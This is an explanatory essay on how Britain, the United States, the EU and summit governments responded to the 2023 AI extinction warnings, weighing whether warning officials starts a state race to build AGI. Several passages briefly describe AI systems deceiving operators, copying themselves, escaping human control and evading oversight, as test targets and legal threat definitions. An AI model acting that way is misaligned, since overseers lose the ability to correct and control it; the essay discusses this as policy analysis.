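# How governments reacted to the 2023 AI extinction warnings, and whether warning them starts a race

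## The warnings of 2023 and the fear that they would start a race

In the spring and summer of 2023, many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence publicly warned governments that it could cause human extinction. They signed open letters, wrote in the press and testified before the United States Senate. Until then, some people who shared their worry had kept quiet around officials, because they expected that a government that learned how powerful AI might become would want to have it first, and that other governments would then want the same. The ignition fear is that telling governments about human-level AI would start or speed up a race between states to build it. Governments first responded to the warnings with a summit, new testing institutes and an American executive order, and people disagree about whether these responses are evidence against the fear.

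Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023. People who speak of extinction risk from AI usually have two routes in mind. Someone may use a model to do something terrible, such as designing a pathogen, or a system more capable than people may pursue its own goals and resist being switched off. The difference matters to the fear that warnings would start a race. A government has reason to get a weapon it can control before a rival does, but it would have little reason to hurry if it expected to build a machine that nobody could control.

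### The warnings, March to July

The first of the 2023 warnings was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dates the letter 22 March, though it seems to have become public about a week later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded. Business Insider gave an early count of 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Institute's count later reached 31,810.

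The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not use the word extinction in the body of the letter. They came closest when they asked whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

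The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) argued that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may be beyond control. The second argument persuades only readers who already accept that control is in doubt. A defence official who did not accept this would have learned mainly that his country had a lead and could lose it.

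Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AGI since 2001, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, he called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and every large training run, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap as methods improve, and track all the chips sold. He allowed no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. His proposal was extreme, but it addressed the fear of starting a race more directly than the milder requests did, because it would have banned a state project to build AGI as well as OpenAI's.

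On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence; safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape; and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, an agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety research. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

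Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three leading laboratories (Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

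The statement proposed no measures for officials to carry out. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that this was deliberate, because a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". In the press release he went slightly further and called for global action, with the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

The hearing of 25 July discussed existential risk in much more depth than the one in May. One observer, who published quotations on the subject as *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, found that the session dwelt on it "a surprising amount". The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and their requests are in the Senate Judiciary Committee's July volume of *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

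Amodei spent most of his brief testimony on biological risks. He said that current models could already supply, unreliably, some of the steps in making a bioweapon that an amateur cannot look up, and that on a straightforward extrapolation they would supply all of them in two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips so that the United States keeps its lead, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to fund the science of testing. Bengio asked for licences, much more safety research, and work on defences against rogue AI in several secure laboratories "under multilateral oversight to mitigate an AI arms race". Russell supported licensing, a national agency and an international body. He also proposed a kill switch for systems that replicate themselves or break into other computers, and compulsory recall of systems that break the rules.

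The requests varied much more than the warnings did. Bengio was trying to prevent an arms race, while Amodei, at the same table, wanted America to stay ahead. He argued that a secure lead would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. Altman had told the senators in May that American leadership was critical. Officials who wanted to see AI as a contest therefore heard it described that way by some of the people warning them.

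### Who feared a race

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had described the problem in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. He distinguished two ways of looking at powerful AI, which he called the competition frame and the caution frame. People in the competition frame care most about who builds it first, because they expect that country or company to make the decisions that count. They want to move fast and tend to favour an adversarial foreign policy. People in the caution frame worry that a furious race could leave everyone worse off, either because AI systems form dangerous goals of their own and defeat humanity, or because people rush to grab power and lock in their own values. They want to build trust between the major powers and discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research.

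Karnofsky was drawn to both frames, but he thought governments were "far too oriented toward the competition frame". He still wanted officials to be informed about AI. He recommended that they hire and train people who could weigh both frames, fund research on keeping AI systems safe, and gather intelligence on AI in other countries, partly so that they would not start racing against a rival that was far behind. He wanted them to avoid premature action, such as ramping up research into making AI more capable.

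A forum writer discussing Yudkowsky's article stated the fear most plainly. Before ChatGPT, the writer had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, because their interest might turn into investment and bring AGI sooner. ChatGPT and the race it set off changed the writer's position completely. Talking to governments now seemed one of the best options left, above all to prepare them to act within weeks if an AI system badly frightened the world. The writer never withdrew the claim that government interest brings investment, but companies were already racing, so there was much less to gain from staying silent.

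Mikhail Samin restated the worry in August 2023, after the main warnings were out, in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. The race was the lesser of his two main objections. He was more concerned that campaigners would win rules against nearer harms, such as chatbots that help with bioweapons, and that politicians would then consider the matter closed while companies complied and kept building. But he also thought that talk of a dangerous technology can easily tempt governments to invest in it. He wrote that the intelligence community would hear points about capabilities "ten times louder than danger-related points". His example was a campaign group's claim that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and bring down the internet. He thought the claim was wrong and might persuade somebody to invest in AI for offensive hacking. The group changed the text on its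 page after he complained.

Samin did not recommend silence either. He thought campaigners should explain extinction risk openly and carefully, because officials who hear only about misuse will treat AI as something to guard and keep, like a powerful gun that also makes money. By that reasoning, Amodei's testimony about bioweapons was more likely to start a race than the one-sentence statement of 30 May. Samin later added two notes to his post. In one he said that he had somewhat updated his views, and in the other that he had changed his mind further and that the post no longer fully represented him. He did not say in either note whether he had dropped the race argument.

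These are three people, and nobody has published a count of how many others agreed. The most likely source for one is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which collected answers from 107 people in the field about 53 possible goals in October and November 2022, but the researchers released the results only on request. Embarrassment would also explain silence before 2023 as well as the fear of starting a race does. Hendrycks called his statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), is about how difficult people find it to speak of the most severe risks.

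### From a warning to a race

None of these writers set the mechanism out in full. Put together, their remarks give a chain of five steps, and each can fail.

1. **Officials hear the warning.** After sworn testimony in the Senate this was close to certain in Washington. The warnings were also open to everyone, so nobody could tell one government without telling its rivals.

2. **They believe it.** This went slowly. In May the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence of Altman's about superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to "the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus had to point out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that he had never said what was. Ten weeks later Blumenthal himself spoke of human extinction as an existential threat. Other listeners had a ready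 reason to disbelieve: Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited the linguist Emily Bender, for whom the talk of monsters was a distraction from data theft and bias. An official who agreed with Bender would neither race for AGI nor restrain it.

3. **They infer power more than danger.** The whole fear hangs on this step. Warnings about AI nearly always contain an advertisement for it. Russell, in the middle of testimony about losing control, put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet". In May Senator Lindsey Graham went within a few minutes from licences to China to whether a drone could pick its own target. (Altman said that nobody should allow it, and that it could be done.) Yet the inference is not automatic. Blumenthal brought up the Manhattan Project in July as proof that the country can do big things, and the big thing he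 wanted was control over AI.

4. **They fund a programme.** A government that wants AGI first may have a cheaper course, which is to leave its companies alone and buy what they make. In 1942 no private firm was about to build an atomic bomb. In 2023 several were already trying to build AGI.

5. **Rivals answer.** They have to notice the programme, believe that it could succeed, and have the chips and the people to respond.

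All five steps happening is less likely than any one of them. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about a third of the time. Those numbers are only illustrative, and the first four steps would do harm even without the fifth, since a single large state programme could bring AGI sooner. Someone could also think a race fairly unlikely and still fear that a warning would start one. If a race between states would be a catastrophe and officials would probably do nothing useful with a warning, then even a small chance of starting a race is a reason to keep quiet. The case for speaking depends just as much on the chance that a warned government would slow AI development.

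### What the fear predicts

If the fear is right, governments that took in the warnings should have moved towards building more capable AI. They should have first put new money into it and then directed a project themselves, with officials justifying the project by what AGI would do for national power. They should also have become more secretive, and rivals should have followed, citing the first country's actions as their reason.

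The claim that warnings don't start a race has a modest and a bold version. The modest version is that the warnings made no difference, because ChatGPT or military rivalry would have led governments to spend the same amount on AI anyway. The bold version is that warnings push governments towards restraint. The year had a summit and no state project to build AGI, as we would expect if either version were true. This is also consistent with the fear coming true later, since Karnofsky, the forum writer and Samin didn't say when it would.

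A later race would also be ambiguous evidence, because anyone could see from the companies' products how capable AI was becoming, without reading about extinction. A crash programme in 2025 or 2026 would therefore support the fear that the warnings would start a race only if the officials behind it had got the idea at least partly from the people who warned them. The reasons officials gave are better evidence of this than the order of events.

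### What counts as a crash programme, and what as restraint

A crash programme is an urgent project that a state directs and funds at an exceptional level to reach a single technical goal. The Manhattan Project is the standard example. Restraint is government action that slows, limits or sets conditions on AI development. It can be weak, meaning duties to test and report, or strong, meaning binding limits.

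| | Crash programme | Weak restraint | Strong restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the work | A state office sets the goal and the timetable | Companies, while a public body watches | Companies, inside limits that the state sets |
| Aim | One technical goal, such as the first AGI | To learn what models can do | To keep some systems unbuilt or off the market |
| State spending | Far above ordinary research budgets | Enough to pay testers | Enough to pay inspectors |
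| What is binding | Orders and contracts to build | Duties to test and report | Licences, ceilings or bans, with penalties |

Public funding for AI does not by itself amount to a crash programme. Karnofsky and Amodei both asked for public money for safety research and the science of testing. For scale, Karnofsky put the combined budgets of the National Science Foundation and DARPA, two of the main American research funders, at over $10 billion a year. A grant scheme or a shared computer for universities is small beside that and has no single goal. A subsidy for private data centres may be enormous and still not qualify, because the companies decide what to build. Such a subsidy would help a race along without being a government project, so it should be recorded separately.

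Promises are also hard to classify. When companies agree to test their models because a president has asked them to, the agreement may change what they do, but they are not obliged to keep it. It doesn't count even as weak restraint until a law or an order makes it compulsory. In July, Blumenthal likewise complained that the commitments the White House had just obtained were "unspecific and unenforceable".

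Export controls on chips are even harder to classify as restraint or competition, because they slow AI development only abroad and a government may adopt them to stay ahead. Amodei argued that a protected lead makes it possible to adopt strict rules at home. The controls count as part of a policy of restraint only if those rules follow, and otherwise as competition.

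## What governments did between May 2023 and October 2024

### Britain turns a capability fund into a testing body

Britain was spending public money on AI before the warnings began. In March 2023, a week before the date on the pause letter, the government budgeted about £900 million for computing power. It had also just announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. On 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million. In the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised to build "sovereign" capabilities, spread AI through public services and make the country "globally competitive in this strategic technology". The money would pay for foundation model infrastructure and for AI for the public sector, and the taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

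The warnings cannot have caused this plan, because it came before them. With its new money, national goal and direct access to the top of government, it looks like the start of the race that people had feared, but it also included safety from the beginning. In April, Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of such systems.

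The UK taskforce's remit changed in June 2023. On the 18th, less than three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who in April had published an article in the Financial Times called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus of the coming months, ahead of a global summit that Britain would host later in the year. The taskforce's budget stayed at £100 million, and AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models.

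On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and by the end of October it had 150, Hogarth (2023) reported. Bengio joined the advisory board, alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, became a partner. Hogarth praised the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, for his "General Groves" energy, after the general who ran the Manhattan Project, although Ilott was assembling a team to test AI systems.

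On 19 September, a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), still gave the taskforce three jobs: safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. Ministers separated them only in November, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explained that the institute took the safety research and the testing, while the department kept the other two jobs. The promotional half of the April plan therefore continued in another part of the same ministry.

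An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to block them. Britain's AI Safety Institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model, and it depended on companies for access to their models. By early 2024 it had reported that it had begun testing models before their release.

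The institute's planned tests closely resembled the concerns in the warnings. Besides help with weapons and cyberattacks, it planned to test whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt to human intervention, or help to create more powerful AI. The government promised to fund the institute at its 2024–25 level every year until 2030, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Ministers also had growth in mind. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) argued that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain.

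### British computers

UK funding for computing power grew at the same time. On the first day of the summit, Donelan tripled the budget of the AI Research Resource, a set of shared computers for researchers, to £300 million (UK Research and Innovation's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*). Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,000 Nvidia chips, got most of the attention. The government expected it to be ten times faster than any computer then in the country. Three weeks later the Chancellor added £500 million over two years, mainly for scientists and start-ups (the UK government's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023)). That brought planned investment in computing to more than £1.5 billion, according to Research Connect's *Autumn Statement 2023 Sets Out Spending Plans for UK R&D* (2023).

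This was the largest public sum in any of the British measures, at least fifteen times the taskforce's initial funding, and more than a third of it came after the warnings. It is hard to classify because researchers would use the same machines to test the safety features of advanced models and to look for new drugs and clean energy. The safety institute had priority access, and Hogarth's taskforce had helped set up Isambard-AI. But ministers justified the November money by science and the needs of start-ups, and hardly at all by safety.

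In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of tech and AI plans, including £800 million for a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh and the £500 million from the previous November, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The £300 million for the AI Research Resource went ahead, The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reported. Peter Kyle, the new minister, said that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", because his predecessors had never allocated the money (*Times Higher Education's Kyle (2024)*). Labour later changed its mind and promised up to £750 million for Edinburgh and £1 billion more for AI computing, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. The 2024 cut is decent evidence that Britain was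 not in a race to AGI then, because a state that believed it was in one would be unlikely to shelve its biggest computer over unallocated funding.

### American promises and the executive order

The first result in Washington came on 21 July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, guard the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of these commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments cost the government nothing, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

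President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the British summit. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. Most of it instructed federal agencies on subjects from fraud to hiring, and only a short part bound AI companies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to the government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

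Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". He defined this as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The legal definition included three examples of such a threat: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The third is also the second route to extinction described in the warnings.

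Companies had to report to the government any training under way or planned, who owned the model's weights and how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, published guidance for these tests, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real events and self-replication.

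Biden set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, counting all the additions, multiplications and similar steps a computer performs to train a model. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty probably did not apply to any general-purpose model already on sale.

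Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, with their location and total power. The line here was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. Running flat out, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Isambard-AI, the pride of the British programme, would have fallen well below this line. A chip of its generation performs something like 10^15 operations per second, so 5,000 of them manage about 5 × 10^18, a twentieth of the American threshold. (Manufacturers quote higher speeds for less precise arithmetic, which would narrow the gap without closing it.)

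The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Presidents mostly use it to increase production, but Biden used it to get information because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The same reports could also help a government that wanted to take over AGI development, since it would first need to know where the big clusters were, who held the best models and how well they guarded them.

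Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, pointed out that the reporting duty clearly covered the results of tests companies ran, but that it was ambiguous whether they had to run any. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, warned that requiring companies only to report results would discourage them from testing at all. These provisions did not require a licence or allow officials to stop a training run.

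A good deal of the order was also about winning. Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and he wanted to attract the world's AI talent to America and keep it there. American cloud companies would have to report foreigners who used their computers to train large models, a measure similar in purpose to the chip export controls his administration had tightened two weeks before. But he also wrote that leadership required safeguards as well as technological advances, and that the government should promote these safeguards to other nations, "including our competitors". The order fits both Karnofsky's competition frame and his caution frame, sometimes within the same paragraph.

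It was a weak but real restraint. The White House reported in January 2024 that Commerce had used the Act to compel reports. In September the department proposed a standing rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the rescission to 20 January 2025.

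The Commerce Department also set up an American safety institute, inside NIST, in early November 2023. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, less than a tenth of Britain's initial funding for its taskforce. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, again voluntarily, to let the institute see major new models before and after release. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, which covered the new bodies in Britain, America and Singapore, argued that such institutes were meant to learn about a technology early, because by the time a government understands what it does, people may already depend on it too much for officials to change its course. By that argument, a testing body with no powers is still a sensible first step, provided somebody later acts on what it finds.

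### The Senate's forums and the $32 billion

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings on AI, called the AI Insight Forums. At the 6 December forum, on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", senators heard as direct a warning as any legislature received.

Bourgon told the senators in his written statement that the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI too soon was human extinction. He asked for a federal office to license frontier development, and for the new safety institute to have the power to stop dangerous projects. He also wanted a coalition of countries that would neither build such AI nor let others build it until scientists agreed it was safe. The United States and its allies would withhold advanced chips from countries outside the coalition. He asked Congress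 to keep a registry of advanced chips and to explore placing all large clusters under one monitoring regime, without exceptions for governments or militaries, which would have ruled out a state AGI project.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disagreed with the framing. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) discussed Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" and compared the alarm with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. She still suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because policymakers couldn't tell which experts were right. It would define AGI, devise tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan a response.

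The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy. They wanted the government to raise its spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They asked other committees to do further work on the risks, including when the law should require testing before release, how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be. They left out Bourgon's proposals for licences and a coalition.

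Of everything governments did in these eighteen months, the Senate roadmap best fits the fear that warnings start a race. Senators attended a meeting about human extinction and then asked for $32 billion to advance AI. But the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had proposed it in March 2021, when hardly anyone was warning Congress about extinction. The senators also proposed to spread the money over many agencies and purposes, including testing AI, and set no single technical goal. The roadmap was not binding, and Congress did not appropriate the money.

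### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the memorandum on AI and national security that his order had also called for. Its three aims were for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI, use AI for national security, and build international agreement on how to govern AI. He told agencies to speed up construction of data centres and their power supplies, make it easier for foreign AI experts to come and work in America, and treat rivals' theft of AI secrets as a high priority for intelligence.

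He made the safety institute the companies' main point of contact in government and told it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if their developers agreed. A companion framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including any that would remove human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The memorandum made AI much more a matter of national security, largely for reasons of American power, which fits the fear that warnings start a race. That fear also implies a government effort to build AGI, but Biden did not order any agency to build it. He still expected private companies to build the best models, and he wanted the government to protect, test and buy them. The memorandum bound federal agencies, but testing stayed voluntary for companies, and it provided no funding of its own. The administration evidently saw the memorandum as consistent with the 2023 order.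 In another order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Biden cited both documents for the same priority, a "fair, open, and competitive AI ecosystem".

### Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

The British summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union published a joint declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. Later in the text, the governments acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional.

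In the Bletchley Declaration, governments put the main responsibility on developers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, a short post, reproduces what it describes as the most important paragraph. In it, governments "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments did not require this, fund it or appoint anyone to inspect it.

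The delegates were less alarmed than the people who had warned them. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the summit's official readout described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and posing no existential risk. Bourgon, who expected later systems to cause extinction, agreed with this assessment of current ones. CSIS also noted that discussion of cyberattacks covered only criminals and other non-state groups. Officials in Washington worried a great deal about Chinese cyberattacks, but raising them would have been awkward with China attending.

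On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments and the European Union met with ten AI organisations to discuss working together on safety tests. China was not included (the UK government's *Safety Testing*, 2023). The same day, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, with the United States and Singapore as partners (the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The countries at the summit also agreed to a scientific report on advanced AI, and the British government asked Bengio to lead it. His team would summarise the evidence without recommending policies.

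Daniel Castro expected the Bletchley Declaration to discourage governments from funding AI. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, he complained that so many governments had lent respectability to the idea of existential risk, and asked why policymakers would fund advances in AI that might bring a catastrophe closer. Within three weeks, British ministers found another £500 million for computers. The people who had kept quiet for fear of a race expected the opposite of Castro, that talk of extinction would make governments spend more on AI. The British budget gives little support to either prediction.

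The leaders of the Group of Seven rich democracies launched a parallel effort, the Hiroshima process, in that city in May 2023. On 30 October, the day of Biden's order, they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven kinds of action, such as testing for risks before and after release, publishing what a model can and can't do, and securing it against theft.

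The second summit, held by South Korea and Britain on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the most demanding promise of the period. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* named one Chinese signatory, Zhipu.ai. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models and to say at what point it would consider a risk "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish the details. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI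 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations signed later.

A promise not to develop a model is much stronger than a promise to test it. Taken literally, it would halt work as the pause letter had asked, though only when a particular danger appeared. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it, and no government promised to check.

Governments did somewhat less at Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on cooperation. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories, which do not include China. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work out risk thresholds together, for instance for a model that could evade human oversight or help to make weapons of mass destruction.

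### What the European Union added to its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, about two years before the warnings. The draft sorted AI by use, with strict rules for systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states had added some provisions on these models to their version by December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT launched. The European Parliament added its own rules for foundation models in June 2023.

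France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken these rules in November 2023, partly to protect young European AI companies, by proposing that developers regulate themselves. They failed, and the final law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to the businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, counts as a possible "systemic risk" unless the provider can show otherwise. Its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and as a last resort the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

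That last power makes the Act the only measure of the period that comes close to strong restraint. But the Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models applied a year later, so nobody had to meet them in the period covered here. AI for military and national security purposes is exempt, so the Act would not prevent a European government from building AGI for its army. The warnings deserve at most part of the credit, because the Act had been in draft for two years by 2023 and ChatGPT alone had given legislators a reason to add general-purpose models.

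### The score and the sums

In the table, "voluntary restraint" means that a government asked for tests or limits without making them compulsory. Under the definitions given earlier, such promises do not yet count as restraint.

| Measure | Public money | Whom it bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, first remit (April 2023) | £100 million | Nobody | Promotion |
| UK taskforce under Hogarth, then AI Safety Institute | The same £100 million, then yearly funding | Nobody | Voluntary restraint |
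| UK computing power | Over £1.5 billion planned, £1.3 billion shelved in 2024 | Nobody | Both, mainly promotion |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | None | Nobody; 15 companies promised | Voluntary restraint |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | None of its own | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds; agencies | Both |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary restraint |
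| G7 code of conduct (October 2023) | None | Nobody | Voluntary restraint |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | None | Nobody | Voluntary restraint |
| Senate roadmap (May 2024) | $32 billion a year proposed | Nobody | Both, mainly promotion |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | None | Nobody; 16 companies promised | Voluntary restraint |
| EU AI Act on general-purpose models | Mostly costs to companies | Providers on the EU market, from August 2025 | Restraint |
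| National security memorandum (October 2024) | None of its own | Federal agencies | Both, mainly promotion |

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $35 billion in today's money, as American consumer prices have risen roughly seventeen- or eighteenfold since then. The British taskforce's £100 million was about 1/280 of that, at $1.25 to the pound, and the American institute's first budget was about 1/3,500. Everything Britain planned to spend on computing power, before the cuts, was about 1/20.

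Adjusting for inflation understates the atomic bomb's burden on the economy. The bomb cost two billion dollars, about 0.9 per cent of US output in 1945, and the same share of 2024 output would be around $250 billion. Britain's planned spending on computing was about 0.06 per cent of its annual output.

Only the $32 billion a year the senators proposed is on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One year of it would nearly have covered the project's entire cost in today's money. It would have been about 0.1 per cent of the US economy a year, roughly half the wartime project's average share.

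## The view that the fear was mistaken

By October 2024 no government had announced anything like a Manhattan Project for AI. On one reading of the record, the people who had kept quiet around officials for fear of starting a race were wrong. Governments heard that AI might kill everyone and tried to find out how dangerous it was instead of racing to build it. Few people have argued this explicitly. The writers who come closest were arguing against a different fear, so their evidence has to be applied to this one with care.

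### The argument from the missing programme

The absence of a race counts against the fear only if officials heard the warnings, and some very senior ones did. Stewart, who writes the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, reports that Yudkowsky's TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Schumer opened the Senate's closed forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023 by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

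Governments first responded to the warnings with safety measures. Ministers had set up Britain's taskforce to build national capability, but by the autumn it was recruiting people to test models for danger. Biden's order made companies report their test results. A year after the order, no government had publicly begun a crash programme.

The fear had a good chance to come true in 2023, because some of the people warning officials had also told them how valuable AGI would be, or that America ought to stay ahead. Samin expected officials to listen mainly to that. If they had, Britain would probably have kept its taskforce on capability, or given it more money for capability work.

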